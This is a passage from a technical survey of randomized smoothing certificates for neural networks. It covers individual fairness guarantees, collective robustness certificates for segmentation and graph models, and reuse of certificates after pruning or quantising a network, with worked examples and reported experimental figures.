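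Yeom and Fredrikson prove that the metric is minimal for Gaussian noise with weighted ℓ2 metrics and for Laplace noise with weighted ℓ1 metrics, meaning that no smaller metric in the same family would hold for every base network. This matters because more noise than necessary would reduce accuracy. If the weight of one feature were lowered while the noise stayed the same, a base network that changes class exactly at x along that feature would break the tighter limit after a small enough step. Minimality concerns the worst base network, so a particular network might satisfy the same metric with less noise.

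### Turning probabilities into decisions

The lender has to approve or refuse each applicant. If it takes the more probable class, it approves Ann, whose approval probability is 0.525, and refuses Ben, whose approval probability is 0.475. The distance between their outcomes rises from 0.05 to 1, while the metric's limit is still about 0.05. Adding more noise can't fix this, because a smoothed classifier that gives more than one answer still has a decision boundary.

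The lender could instead draw each decision at random with the probabilities in h(x). This keeps the fairness guarantee in the sense of Dwork and colleagues. The expected accuracy is the average probability that h gives to the correct class. But Ann might be refused and Ben approved, and the lender could give neither of them any reason except the random draw.

The lender can also use the vote-share threshold to avoid giving close neighbours opposite automatic decisions. It decides automatically only when one class has a share above Φ(ε/σ), and passes all other cases to a person. Φ⁻¹ of the approval share is then above ε/σ for an automatically approved applicant and below −ε/σ for an automatically refused one. These values differ by more than 2ε/σ, so by the Lipschitz form the two applicants are more than 2ε apart. However, one applicant can still get an automatic decision while a close neighbour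 is referred to a person.

### Tests on four datasets

Yeom and Fredrikson tested their method on four datasets. For Adult, the model uses five numerical features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For COMPAS, it uses eight features to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. For the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List (SSL), it uses eight features to predict a score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. For Seizure, it uses 178 readings of the brain's electrical activity, taken within one second, to detect whether the person is having a seizure.

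On each dataset they trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. They took the metric's feature weights from a logistic regression trained on the same data and rescaled them to an average of 1. This leaves open whether the data are a suitable basis for deciding which people are similar. A weight of 1 corresponds to a noise level of 0.40. Once two people differ by one unit in a feature with that weight, the limit on the total variation distance reaches 1 and rules out nothing, because the distance can never exceed 1.

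On Seizure, the unsmoothed network was 96.6% accurate, compared with 82.2% for logistic regression. Smoothing with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 metrics. On Adult, COMPAS and SSL, the unsmoothed network was within 1.5 points of logistic regression, and the Gaussian-smoothed models roughly matched or beat logistic regression. Laplace noise did worse, even for the ℓ1 metrics for which it is minimal. Yeom and Fredrikson attribute this to its heavy tails, which place more of the noisy copies far from the original input.

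These results show that the noise can have little effect on accuracy, but they are weaker support for using smoothing in lending or policing. On the three datasets where fairness between people matters, a logistic regression was about as accurate, and anyone can read a fairness metric for it from its coefficients without running a model 100,000 times per person. The one large gain over the linear model was on brain signals. The accuracy figures also describe a model that returns the top class, which Yeom and Fredrikson note is incompatible with the fairness guarantee. Their other measure of usefulness, the average probability given to the correct class, is compatible with the guarantee.

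### How many pairs does a sample cover?

The fairness theorems concern exact class probabilities, but a lender only has estimates. Yeom and Fredrikson call a model with random outputs (ε, δ)-individually fair if

for all x, x′: D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here ε is a tolerance and δ is a failure probability. N runs per input provably achieve this with δ = 2m·exp(−4Nε²/m²), where m is the number of classes. With N = 100,000, ε = 0.01 and two classes, δ = 4e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00018.

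The proof shows that each pair of inputs, considered separately, has a 0.00018 chance of breaking the limit. It fixes two inputs and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, to the runs at those inputs. The definition could also be read as saying that there is a 0.00018 chance that at least one pair breaks the limit, but the proof does not support this far stronger guarantee.

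Among 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs. If each pair has at most a 0.00018 probability of exceeding its limit, then on average at most about 90 pairs will exceed theirs. The real number may be much smaller, since many pairs will be well inside their limits. But a lawyer for a rejected applicant might search all 499,500 pairs for the worst-treated one.

For a fixed list of people, the lender can cover every pair by choosing a smaller δ, because the chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the chances for each pair. With about 215,000 runs per applicant, that sum falls below 0.001 for all 499,500 pairs. The smaller δ takes little extra computation because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Levine and colleagues use the same kind of sum for saliency maps, where 8,192 runs are enough to estimate all 150,528 values in an image to within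 0.031, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within that margin.

The exact model h is fair to every pair, with no failure probability. The sampled version's guarantee covers only the number of pairs it was planned for, because a sum over pairs cannot cover the infinitely many pairs in a continuous input space.

### Bounding how far an output can move

A vote only makes sense if the outputs are classes. Many networks instead return an image, a box around an object, or a long list of numbers that other software takes as input. If we average such outputs over noisy copies of the input, a single extreme output can shift the average a long way. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) uses a method that tolerates outliers. It assumes only that the distance between outputs is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

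Centre smoothing runs the network on noisy copies of x and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The smoothed output is the centre of that ball.

To bound how far the centre can move, take a larger ball around the centre at x, with a radius R large enough that the ball contains more than half of the noisy outputs at x and at every x′ within ε of x. The smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs at x′ then has a radius of at most R. The probabilities of the two balls at x′ add up to more than one, so the balls must share a point. Both centres are within R of that point, so they are at most 2R apart.

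The required size of the ball follows from the Lipschitz form. Whether the output lands in the ball is a yes-or-no property of the noisy copy, so its probability obeys the same bound as a class probability. If a ball contains more than Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x, it still contains more than half of the outputs at every x′ within ε of x. When ε = σ, the ball must therefore contain more than 84.1% of the outputs at x, the same threshold as for global robustness.

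In practice the bound is looser. Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for some distances, so no known method is always fast. Kumar and Goldstein instead pick the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which at worst doubles the radius and raises the bound from 2R to 3R. They also enlarge the required share to allow for sampling error. With ε = σ, 10,000 runs to measure the distances, and a margin of 0.05 for errors in locating the centre, the required share rises from 0.841 to about 0.886. If 88.6% of the sampled outputs lie within 0.2 of the centre, the output is certified to move by at most 0.6.

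Kumar and Goldstein allow a failure probability of 0.005 for finding the centre and 0.005 for measuring the radius, so the certificate holds with 99% confidence. Computing the output at x′ takes a fresh sample, which may be unrepresentative, so this confidence applies to one x′ at a time rather than to all pairs at once.

The Gaussian fairness theorem also fixes in advance how much the output can change over any given distance, whereas this method requires measuring R at each input. R may be tiny where the network is steady, but useless elsewhere.

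### Similar faces

Changing only the skin tone in a photograph of a face can change thousands of pixels, while photographs of two different people in the same pose may be closer in pixel distance. A weighted distance on pixels is therefore a poor measure of how similar two people are. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduces LASSI, a method that defines similarity in a different space.

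The method uses Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers, its latent code, and can convert the code back into exactly the same image. For an attribute such as pale skin, the method averages the codes of images with the attribute and subtracts the average for images without it to get a vector a. Adding a multiple of a to a face's code and decoding the result gives a similar face with paler or darker skin. The faces treated as similar to x are those whose codes lie on the short line segment E(x) + t·a, where E(x) is the latent code of x and t is between −1 and 1. The same set would be a complicated curve in pixel space.

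A second network R turns the latent code into a representation of 512 numbers, and a classifier C uses that representation to answer a question such as whether the person is smiling. During training, LASSI samples points on the segment and penalises R for sending them far apart. This encourages similar treatment but guarantees nothing, so certification takes further steps:

1. Encode the photograph x as E(x).
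2. Apply centre smoothing to R, with noise only along the direction a. This gives a centre r and a distance d_cs, such that the smoothed representation of every similar face lies within d_cs of r.
3. Run CERTIFY on C at r, with noise in the representation space. This gives a radius d_rs within which the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same.
4. Certify x if d_cs is smaller than d_rs.

The first smoothing confines the whole segment to a ball, and the second shows that the classifier's prediction is constant on a larger ball. Either sampling step can fail, so the total failure probability is the sum of their failure probabilities. For example, if centre smoothing had a failure probability of 0.01 and CERTIFY had one of 0.001, the total would be 0.011.

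Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and on FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced across seven racial groups. They compared it with standard training and with training that added synthetic images of similar faces. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy and the second is the percentage of test images that the procedure certified as fair.

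| Task and sensitive attribute | Standard training | Synthetic images added | LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; pale skin | 86.3 / 0.6 | 85.7 / 12.2 | 85.9 / 98.0 |
| Smiling; youth | 86.3 / 38.2 | 85.9 / 43.0 | 86.3 / 98.8 |
| Smiling; pale skin, youth and blond hair together | 86.2 / 0.0 | 86.4 / 3.6 | 85.5 / 86.5 |
| Wearing earrings; pale skin | 81.3 / 24.3 | 81.0 / 40.4 | 85.0 / 98.5 |
| Age group, all groups; race | 42.2 / 0.0 | 39.9 / 0.0 | 41.5 / 65.9 |

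The certified share rose steeply. Accuracy improved on the earrings task and changed little on the others. The samples were small (312 images from CelebA and 343 from FairFace) because evaluating one image took up to six seconds.

A classifier that always answered "no earrings" would be fair in this sense and right for 78.2% of the test images. LASSI was right for 85.0%, so it achieved its fairness while still using the content of the images. The 0.6% in the first row is the share of people for whom the procedure could prove that the network produced by standard training was fair. That network may also be fair to some of the remaining 99.4%.

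The results also depend heavily on the direction a. When Peychev and colleagues took it from a linear classifier trained to detect the attribute, the certified share for pale skin and smiling was 34.0% with standard training, 90.3% with synthetic images and 98.8% with LASSI. With this direction, adding synthetic images accounts for most of the gain. They suggest that the classifier's direction may also be less affected by traits that tend to accompany the attribute, which a difference between averages can pick up.

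They acknowledge that the guarantee also depends on the generative model in a more basic way. A human observer might consider two faces similar even though no point on the segment decodes to the second face, so the certificate does not cover it. The guarantee is also local, since it concerns one person and the segment around that person's code, and people near the classifier's boundary get no certificate. It therefore does not establish fairness for every pair in the population.

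### Auditing a single decision

A per-person guarantee suits someone who disputes a particular decision. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system for auditing models that their owners want to keep secret. Arc uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly run a calculation without any of them seeing the private data. To audit robustness, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the disputed input, runs the model on each and returns a yes or no at a chosen confidence level. To audit fairness, it changes the noise so that the copies are close to the original under a fairness metric.

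Sampling is then needed only for disputed decisions. But if the applicant's original answer came from a single run of the base network, a successful audit shows only that a smoothed version of the model would treat similar people alike. The base network that made the decision could still have given one of those people a different answer.

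## What can be certified when one attack affects many predictions?

In image segmentation, a network gives every pixel a class such as "road" or "pedestrian", so one altered image can produce thousands of wrong labels. Networks that classify the nodes of a graph have the same weakness. An attacker can also cause errors across separate inputs by adding the same change, called a universal perturbation, to all of them. In all these cases, a collective certificate gives an upper bound on how many predictions one attack can change.

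### Certify each prediction, then count

The simplest way to get a collective certificate for k predictions against attacks of size ε is to run CERTIFY on each prediction with failure probability α/k and count the predictions whose certified radius exceeds ε. With probability at least 1 − α, no attack of size ε can change any of the counted predictions.

The figure α/k comes from the union bound, which adds up the chances of failure, as it did for the pairs of loan applicants. If each of k certificates has at most an α/k chance of being false, the chance that any of them is false is at most α. This holds no matter how the failures are related. In segmentation they are closely related, because the same noisy images supply the votes for every pixel. If α = 0.001 were not divided by k, an image of 1024 × 2048 pixels could have about 2,100 false certificates on average.

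When there are many runs, dividing α reduces the radius only slightly. The earlier example, with 99,000 of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5, had a radius of 1.14. If it were one of 1,000 predictions, each tested at α/1000, its radius would be 1.13.

### Three applicants and one shared change

The count is sound, but it can be much too pessimistic. Suppose Cal, who earns 53 and belongs to group 0, joins Ann and Ben. The loan model scores Ann 2, Ben −2 and Cal 3, so it approves Ann and Cal and refuses Ben. Smoothing does not change these decisions, and the certified radii are 0.49 for Ann, 0.49 for Ben and 0.73 for Cal. A fault in the lender's data feed then adds the same error, of ℓ2 length at most 0.6, to all three applications.

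Counting the radii that exceed the error size of 0.6 guarantees only one of the three decisions, Cal's. But the shared error moves all three scores by the same amount, at most 0.6 × √17 ≈ 2.5. Lowering the scores can reverse Ann's approval and raising them can reverse Ben's refusal, but a single error can't do both, so at least two of the three decisions always stay the same.

The count is sound because each radius covers every perturbation shorter than itself, including a shared one. It is loose because it adds up separate worst cases, and a single perturbation could reach that total only if it were the worst one for both Ann and Ben. Better individual certificates would not tighten the count, since these radii are already exact.

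*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) explains why smoothing certificates do not combine into a stronger guarantee when each one is a ball around the input. Any perturbation of length ε, whatever its direction, falls outside every ball with a radius below ε. Searching for the single perturbation of that length that falls outside the most balls therefore gives the same result as counting the balls with a radius below ε.

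For several outputs of one input, the number of predictions with a certified radius of at least ε is the best possible guarantee from the class probabilities alone. The worst-case base network for each output has a half-space as its decision region, and these half-spaces can all face the same direction. A single perturbation can then change every prediction with a radius below ε.

### SegCertify: a label for every pixel

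In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) applied the counting approach to segmentation. They first considered two direct methods that fail on large images. One treats the whole set of labels as a single class. If each of 100 pixels independently gets its usual label on 99% of noisy copies, all 100 do so on only 37% of copies, so no set of labels has a majority. The other method certifies each pixel separately and takes the smallest radius, so one unstable pixel, perhaps on the edge between road and pavement, can leave the whole image without a useful certificate.

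Their algorithm, SegCertify, fixes the radius in advance and lets unstable pixels drop out:

1. Choose a threshold τ of at least one half, which sets the radius at R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).
2. As in CERTIFY, pick a candidate class for each pixel from a small first sample of noisy copies, and count its votes in a fresh sample.
3. For each pixel, calculate the p-value, which is the chance of getting at least that many votes if the candidate's true probability were only τ.
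4. Correct for the number of pixels tested. Return the candidate where the p-value is small enough, and abstain elsewhere.

With σ = 0.25 and a threshold of τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17. The threshold plays the same role as the vote share Φ(ε/σ) in the global robustness property.

Within this radius, an attacker cannot change a pixel's label to a different class, but may be able to make the model abstain. Suppose "road" has a share of 0.76 at some pixel, with τ = 0.75. In the worst case, a perturbation just inside the radius lowers the share to 0.51. "Road" still has a majority, but its share is below τ, so the model abstains. The label is guaranteed to stay the same throughout the radius only if its share on the original image exceeds 0.91. Fischer and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the guarantee when they say that, within the radius, the abstaining model's output stays the same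 at every pixel where it gives a class. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which builds on SegCertify, repeats the stronger wording.

### Correcting for two million tests

Segmentation networks are large and slow, so Fischer and colleagues used only 100 to 500 noisy copies per image in their main image experiments. With so few copies, the correction in step 4 noticeably raises the share of votes a pixel needs. A single pixel tested alone at α = 0.001 with τ = 0.75 would need 89 votes out of 100. Dividing α by the 2.1 million pixels in a 1024 × 2048 image increases that to 98.

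This division is the Bonferroni correction. SegCertify can instead use the Holm correction, which sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. With α = 0.001 and three p-values of 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0009, Bonferroni accepts only the first, because its limit is 0.00033 for every p-value. Holm's limits are 0.00033, 0.0005 and 0.001, so it accepts all three.

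Holm's later limits are larger, but the total failure probability is still at most α. Suppose the model should abstain at m of the N pixels. Before Holm's procedure first wrongly accepts one of these m pixels, it can have accepted at most the N − m others, so its limit at that point is at most α/m. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the m pixels to have a p-value of α/m or less, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most α.

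The choice of correction made little difference in practice. Bonferroni increased abstentions on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, by at most 0.3 percentage points when the network processed images at a single scale, and by 1.7 points when it combined several scales. Most pixels were far from the threshold under either correction.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. With 300 copies and 2.1 million pixels, even a unanimous vote cannot establish a probability above 0.93. This agrees with the Cityscapes results at 300 copies, where certified accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

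Fischer and colleagues also describe a version that tolerates a few false certificates. In a simulation with a million components, allowing just one error greatly reduced unnecessary abstentions. This suits a collective certificate because, if at most 100 of a million certificates are false, subtracting 100 from the count gives a valid bound.

### How much of an image can SegCertify certify?

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 inputs from each of three datasets. One of these, Pascal Context, contains photographs, and their evaluation used 59 object and background classes. Another, ShapeNet, contains three-dimensional shapes, each represented by 2,048 points that the network assigns to parts of the object. Certified accuracy is the share of pixels or points whose label is both correct and certified. All results below use α = 0.001.

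| Dataset | σ | τ | Noisy copies | Radius | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 48% | 9% |
| Pascal Context | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 10% | 61% |
| ShapeNet | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 78% | 16% |
| ShapeNet | 0.25 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.58 | 39% | 60% |

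In the first row, an ordinary network trained without noise was 96% accurate and took 0.39 seconds per image, while SegCertify took 76 seconds. In the first Pascal Context row, the ordinary network was 74% accurate. The two rows with the larger image radius come from a version that shrinks images further before segmenting them, which removes some of the noise.

A radius of 0.17 is very small for an image of this size. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in about 1,900 of the 6.3 million colour values. Certifying 88% of the pixels in a street scene is an achievement for a network this large, but the certificate covers only attacks that are faint or confined to a small area.

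On ShapeNet, certified accuracy fell steadily as τ rose. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which can move a point onto a different part of the object, where a different label would be correct.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) later applied SegCertify's abstaining model and theorem to maps that explain a network's answer pixel by pixel.

### Different noise for different outputs

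SegCertify's certificates are all balls, so they don't take advantage of the fact that an attacker must change many labels with one perturbation. This requirement constrains the attacker when the labels depend on different parts of the input. An earlier collective certificate, published by Schuchardt and other colleagues in 2021, applies to networks where each output depends only on a small, fixed part of the input. To change two outputs that depend on separate parts, an attacker must split the perturbation between them.

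Many networks are only softly local: each output depends on the whole input, but mostly on nearby parts. Schuchardt and colleagues developed localised smoothing for such networks. It adds different noise for different outputs. To label a pixel in the top left of an image, it adds light noise near that pixel and heavier noise further away. The light noise preserves the detail that the label mostly depends on, and the heavier noise protects against changes further away.

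Let σ_d be the noise level for input coordinate d. Dividing each coordinate by its own noise level turns the problem into ordinary smoothing with σ = 1. If the winning class has probability p_A, its label is therefore guaranteed for every perturbation δ with

Σ δ_d²/σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))².

The certified region is now an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with little noise and wide in directions with a lot. Different outputs have different ellipsoids, so a perturbation outside one may be inside another.

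For example, consider one pixel in the left half of an image and one in the right half. Each pixel's label is predicted with noise of 0.2 in the pixel's own half and 1 in the other half, and has a vote share of 0.977, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2. Let a and b be the squared ℓ2 lengths of the changes to the left and right halves. The left label is guaranteed while 25a + b < 4, and the right label while a + 25b < 4. An attack of length 0.4 can escape either certificate if it changes only that pixel's half. The shortest attack that escapes both has a = b = 0.154, for a total length of 0.55. Against an attack of length 0.5, the certificates taken separately guarantee neither label, but taken together they guarantee that at least one stays unchanged.

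With thousands of labels, a computer has to find the best way to divide the attack. Let b_d be the squared change to coordinate d, and let t_n be 1 if label n is still guaranteed and 0 if it is not. The number of labels that survive is at least the minimum of

t₁ + … + t_k,

subject to Σ b_d ≤ ε² and, for every label n,

Σ b_d/σ_{n,d}² ≥ (1 − t_n)(Φ⁻¹(p_n))².

Here σ_{n,d} is the noise level for label n at coordinate d, and p_n is the probability of label n's winning class. Under the second condition, t_n can be 0 only if the attack has left the ellipsoid for label n. Schuchardt and colleagues make the problem easier by letting each t_n take any value from 0 to 1. This can only lower the minimum, so the guarantee remains valid. For a standard segmentation network, the solver took about 2 seconds per problem, compared with 70 seconds for the network runs.

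### When does localised smoothing help?

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, another segmentation dataset, with α = 0.01. They divided each image into 15 cells and used the same noise distribution for every pixel in a cell. They measured segmentation quality by mean intersection over union (mIOU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over classes.

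When each label was based on 10,240 runs, localised smoothing did better than SegCertify among models with an mIOU above 35%. One localised model had an mIOU 6.1 points higher than a SegCertify model's 46.3%, with a similar average certified radius (0.25 compared with 0.24). The improvement required joint optimisation. For another localised model, counting certificates separately guaranteed nothing beyond a radius of 0.45, while joint optimisation extended the guarantees to 1.15.

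But 15 noise distributions require 15 sets of runs, or 153,600 in total. When SegCertify was also given 153,600 runs, it did better over most of the range, and localised smoothing remained better only for some of the more accurate models. On 50 Cityscapes images, with 24 cells and a different network, localised smoothing did worse than SegCertify at every useful level of accuracy, even with 24 times as many runs in total. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that this network may be less local, or that training it without localised noise may have hurt it. On this evidence, SegCertify is usually the better choice for images when runs are limited.

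Localised smoothing gave better results on graphs. Citeseer is a network of scientific papers, where a classifier predicts each paper's topic from its binary attributes and those of linked papers. The attacker adds or deletes attributes, so the noise does the same at random. With 500,000 runs shared among five clusters of papers, localised smoothing tolerated up to three times as many deletions on average as ordinary smoothing, and its most accurate model was about 7 points more accurate. On Cora-ML, a similar dataset, tolerating 50% more deletions reduced accuracy by 8.6 points. The guarantees against added attributes were weaker in several experiments.

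### One perturbation, many inputs

For a universal perturbation, counting the predictions with a radius above ε still works, as it did for the three applicants. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. Banerjee and Singh use its worst-case value to measure how badly a faulty camera could affect the reading of a string of binary digits, and the same count limits this value. If the smoothed classifier reads all 20 digits in a string correctly and 15 of them have a radius above ε, the shared fault can cause at most five errors.

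A brief search found no smoothing method that improves on this count by using the fact that the perturbation is shared. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) both certify one input at a time. *UniCR* calls its certification "universal" because the method works for many kinds of noise and many ways of measuring a perturbation. It also withstood all the universal attacks in its tests, but its certificates don't cover several inputs jointly. Banerjee and Singh cite CRFL and BagFlip as smoothing-based verifiers for relational properties, but judging by their titles, these are defences against backdoor attacks on federated learning and against poisoned training data.

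The obstacle is that smoothing treats the network as a black box. It records only a vote share for each input, and vote shares contain no information about how the network's answers to different inputs depend on the same δ. A deterministic verifier such as Banerjee and Singh's RACoon can use that dependence because it works from the network's weights.

Using the same network for every prediction does not help either. If two inputs are ten noise levels apart, less than a millionth of their noise distributions overlap. The network's behaviour around one input therefore places almost no constraint on its behaviour around the other, and the worst-case half-spaces can again face the same way.

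The optimisation behind localised smoothing could in principle handle a shared perturbation, since its conditions do not require the labels to come from one input. It would need different noise for different inputs, chosen according to something the attacker cannot alter, such as a digit's position in the string. It still could not improve the guarantee for Ann and Ben. An ellipsoid centred on the input contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so it cannot separate an error that raises both scores from one that lowers them. That would require directional information, such as an estimate of how each vote share changes as the input moves. Fischer and colleagues mention work that uses gradients to enlarge the certified radius for a single input.

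## How can a certificate be carried from one version of a network to another?

A certificate from CERTIFY applies to one smoothed classifier, and therefore to one base network. Engineers often change a network after certifying it, for example by pruning it (setting its smallest weights to zero) or quantising it (storing its weights with fewer bits). Either change can alter the class probabilities, so the old radius is no longer proven. Running CERTIFY again restores the guarantee, but it repeats the full computation for every version, and software that tunes compressed networks may try many versions.

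Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reuse the original certificate in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*. They measure how often the old and new networks disagree on noisy inputs, and reduce the certified radius to account for the disagreement. Below, f is the original base network, f′ is the modified one, and g and g′ are their smoothed classifiers.

### From disagreement to a radius

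For an input x, let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that f and f′ give different classes to the same noisy copy of x:

P(f(x + ε) ≠ f′(x + ε)) ≤ ζ.

Ugare and colleagues call ζ the disparity. Suppose f returns c_A with probability p_A. If f′ returns some other class on a noisy copy, then either f also returned some other class, or the two networks disagree on that copy. The probabilities of these two events are 1 − p_A and at most ζ, so f′ misses c_A with probability at most 1 − p_A + ζ. Therefore

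P(f′(x + ε) = c_A) ≥ p_A − ζ.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base network and any valid lower bound, so if p_A − ζ is above one half, g′ returns c_A for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ). With p_A = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the radius shrinks from 1.28σ to 1.23σ.

In practice, both numbers are estimates. The lower bound on p_A comes from the original certification and fails with probability α, while the estimate of ζ fails with probability α_ζ. By the union bound, the new certificate fails with probability at most α + α_ζ. Ugare and colleagues set α and α_ζ to 0.001 each, so the bound is 0.002.

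Subtracting ζ assumes that every disagreement takes a vote away from c_A. Suppose the lender smooths the loan model with σ = 1 in both features, and rounding moves the cut-off from 50 to 50.5. On about 4% of the noisy copies of Ann's application, the original approves her and the new version refuses her, and the two agree on the rest. Her approval probability falls from 0.686 to 0.642 and her radius from 0.49 to 0.36, exactly as the formula predicts. Ben is usually refused, and in his case every disagreement adds a vote for refusal. His true radius rises from 0.49 to 0.61, but the formula gives only 0.37. A transferred radius can never exceed the original one, even if the new network is more robust.

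### Why the disagreement is cheap to estimate

The number of runs needed to estimate a proportion p to a given accuracy is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Ugare and colleagues calculate that, for a target error of 0.5 percentage points and 99% confidence, it takes 216,900 runs to estimate a true proportion of 0.5 and 41,500 to estimate one of 0.05. A compressed network usually disagrees with the original much less than 5% of the time, so estimating how often they disagree can take even fewer runs.

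For example, suppose f gave c_A 90,000 votes out of 100,000, and f′ gives it 900 votes out of 1,000. Certifying f′ from those 1,000 runs alone, with a failure probability of 0.002, gives a lower bound of 0.87 and a radius of 1.12σ. But if f′ disagreed with f on only two of the 1,000 copies, ζ is 0.011, so the old lower bound of 0.897 falls to 0.886 and the radius is 1.20σ. Reaching 1.20σ without the old certificate would take about 4,000 runs.

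The two networks must classify the same noisy copies, because their vote totals alone are not enough to calculate how often the networks disagree. Two networks that each return c_A on 90% of copies could agree on every copy or disagree on as many as 20%. Ugare and colleagues therefore store the random seeds that generated the original noise, along with f's answer to each copy. Then only f′ has to run, which takes half as long as running both networks on fresh noise. The stored data took up less than 2 MB in their largest test.

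Using the same noise to estimate p_A and ζ does not weaken the guarantee, because the union bound does not need independent estimates. However, the noise must not have influenced the choice of f′. If an engineer tuned f′ to match f's answers on the stored copies, the estimate of ζ would be too low. The bound on the chance of error also grows with each version that reuses the data. With ten versions, the chance that at least one of their certificates for x is false is at most 0.001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.011.

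The method works badly when p_A is close to 1, because Φ⁻¹ is very steep there. With ζ = 0.01, lowering p_A from 0.999 to 0.989 shrinks the radius from 3.09σ to 2.29σ. A proportion that close to 1 also takes few runs to estimate directly. The procedure therefore ignores ζ when the stored lower bound on p_A is above a threshold, and certifies f′ in the ordinary way with the same number of runs. Ugare and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, because these gave the largest average radius on a small set of images. On CIFAR-10, about 35% of inputs were above the threshold at σ = 0.25, but only 3% at σ = 1.

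### How much time does it save?

Ugare and colleagues measured ζ on 500 images per dataset, with σ = 1 and 1,000 runs per image. With weights stored as 8-bit integers, ζ averaged 0.009 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. With 10% of the weights pruned, the averages were 0.010 and 0.008, although an appendix gives 0.02 for the same pruned ImageNet network. The smallest values mostly reflect the number of runs, because even if two networks never disagreed in 1,000 runs, ζ would be about 0.007 at a failure probability of 0.001. The true rate of disagreement may therefore be far lower.

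The largest speed-up in the main experiment was 4.1 times, for the 8-bit network on CIFAR-10. Certifying 500 images from scratch took 2.91 hours, and the incremental method reached the same average certified radius in 0.71 hours. On ImageNet the gain was much smaller. The incremental method took 22.5 hours instead of 27.8 to reach one average radius, and 40.6 hours instead of 53.9 to reach a slightly larger one, speed-ups of 1.24 and 1.33 times.

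They also ran a broader comparison with fewer runs per image. In the table below, a value under 1 means the incremental method was slower than starting again.

| Dataset and network | σ | 16-bit weights | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 1.0 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
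| ImageNet, 50 layers | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 2.0 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

Heavier pruning reduces the speed-up because the networks disagree more often. On ImageNet, ζ rose to between 0.07 and 0.09 when 20% of the weights were pruned. More noise increases the speed-up because it moves p_A further below 1, which makes direct estimation take more computation. But it also makes the smoothed classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the original smoothed classifier was right for 76.6% of images at σ = 0.25 and 55.6% at σ = 1, so the least accurate models had the largest speed-ups.

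These figures exclude the time spent certifying the original network, so the method saves time only if that certificate is needed anyway or if there are several new versions to certify. It also works best when the new network is run relatively few times. In a test on CIFAR-10, ordinary certification gave a larger average radius once the new network was run about three-quarters as many times as the original.

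### Where do the two networks agree?

If both estimates are valid, g and g′ return c_A throughout the ball with the transferred radius, so the two smoothed classifiers are Top-1 equivalent on that ball. The guarantee for the base networks is much weaker. The disparity limits how often f and f′ disagree under noise centred on x, but they could still disagree on x itself, because a single point has probability zero under a Gaussian distribution.

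The bound on disagreement also weakens quickly with distance from x. By the Lipschitz form, the probability of disagreement at x + δ is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ζ) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).

With ζ = 0.01 at x, this limit is 0.09 at a distance of σ and 0.37 at 2σ. Certifying 500 test images therefore does not show that the two networks agree on inputs between those images, or on a new kind of input.

### Proving agreement over a whole region

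Differential verification covers every input in a chosen region, with no sampling error. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) takes two networks with the same structure but different weights and tries to prove that they are ε-equivalent throughout the region.

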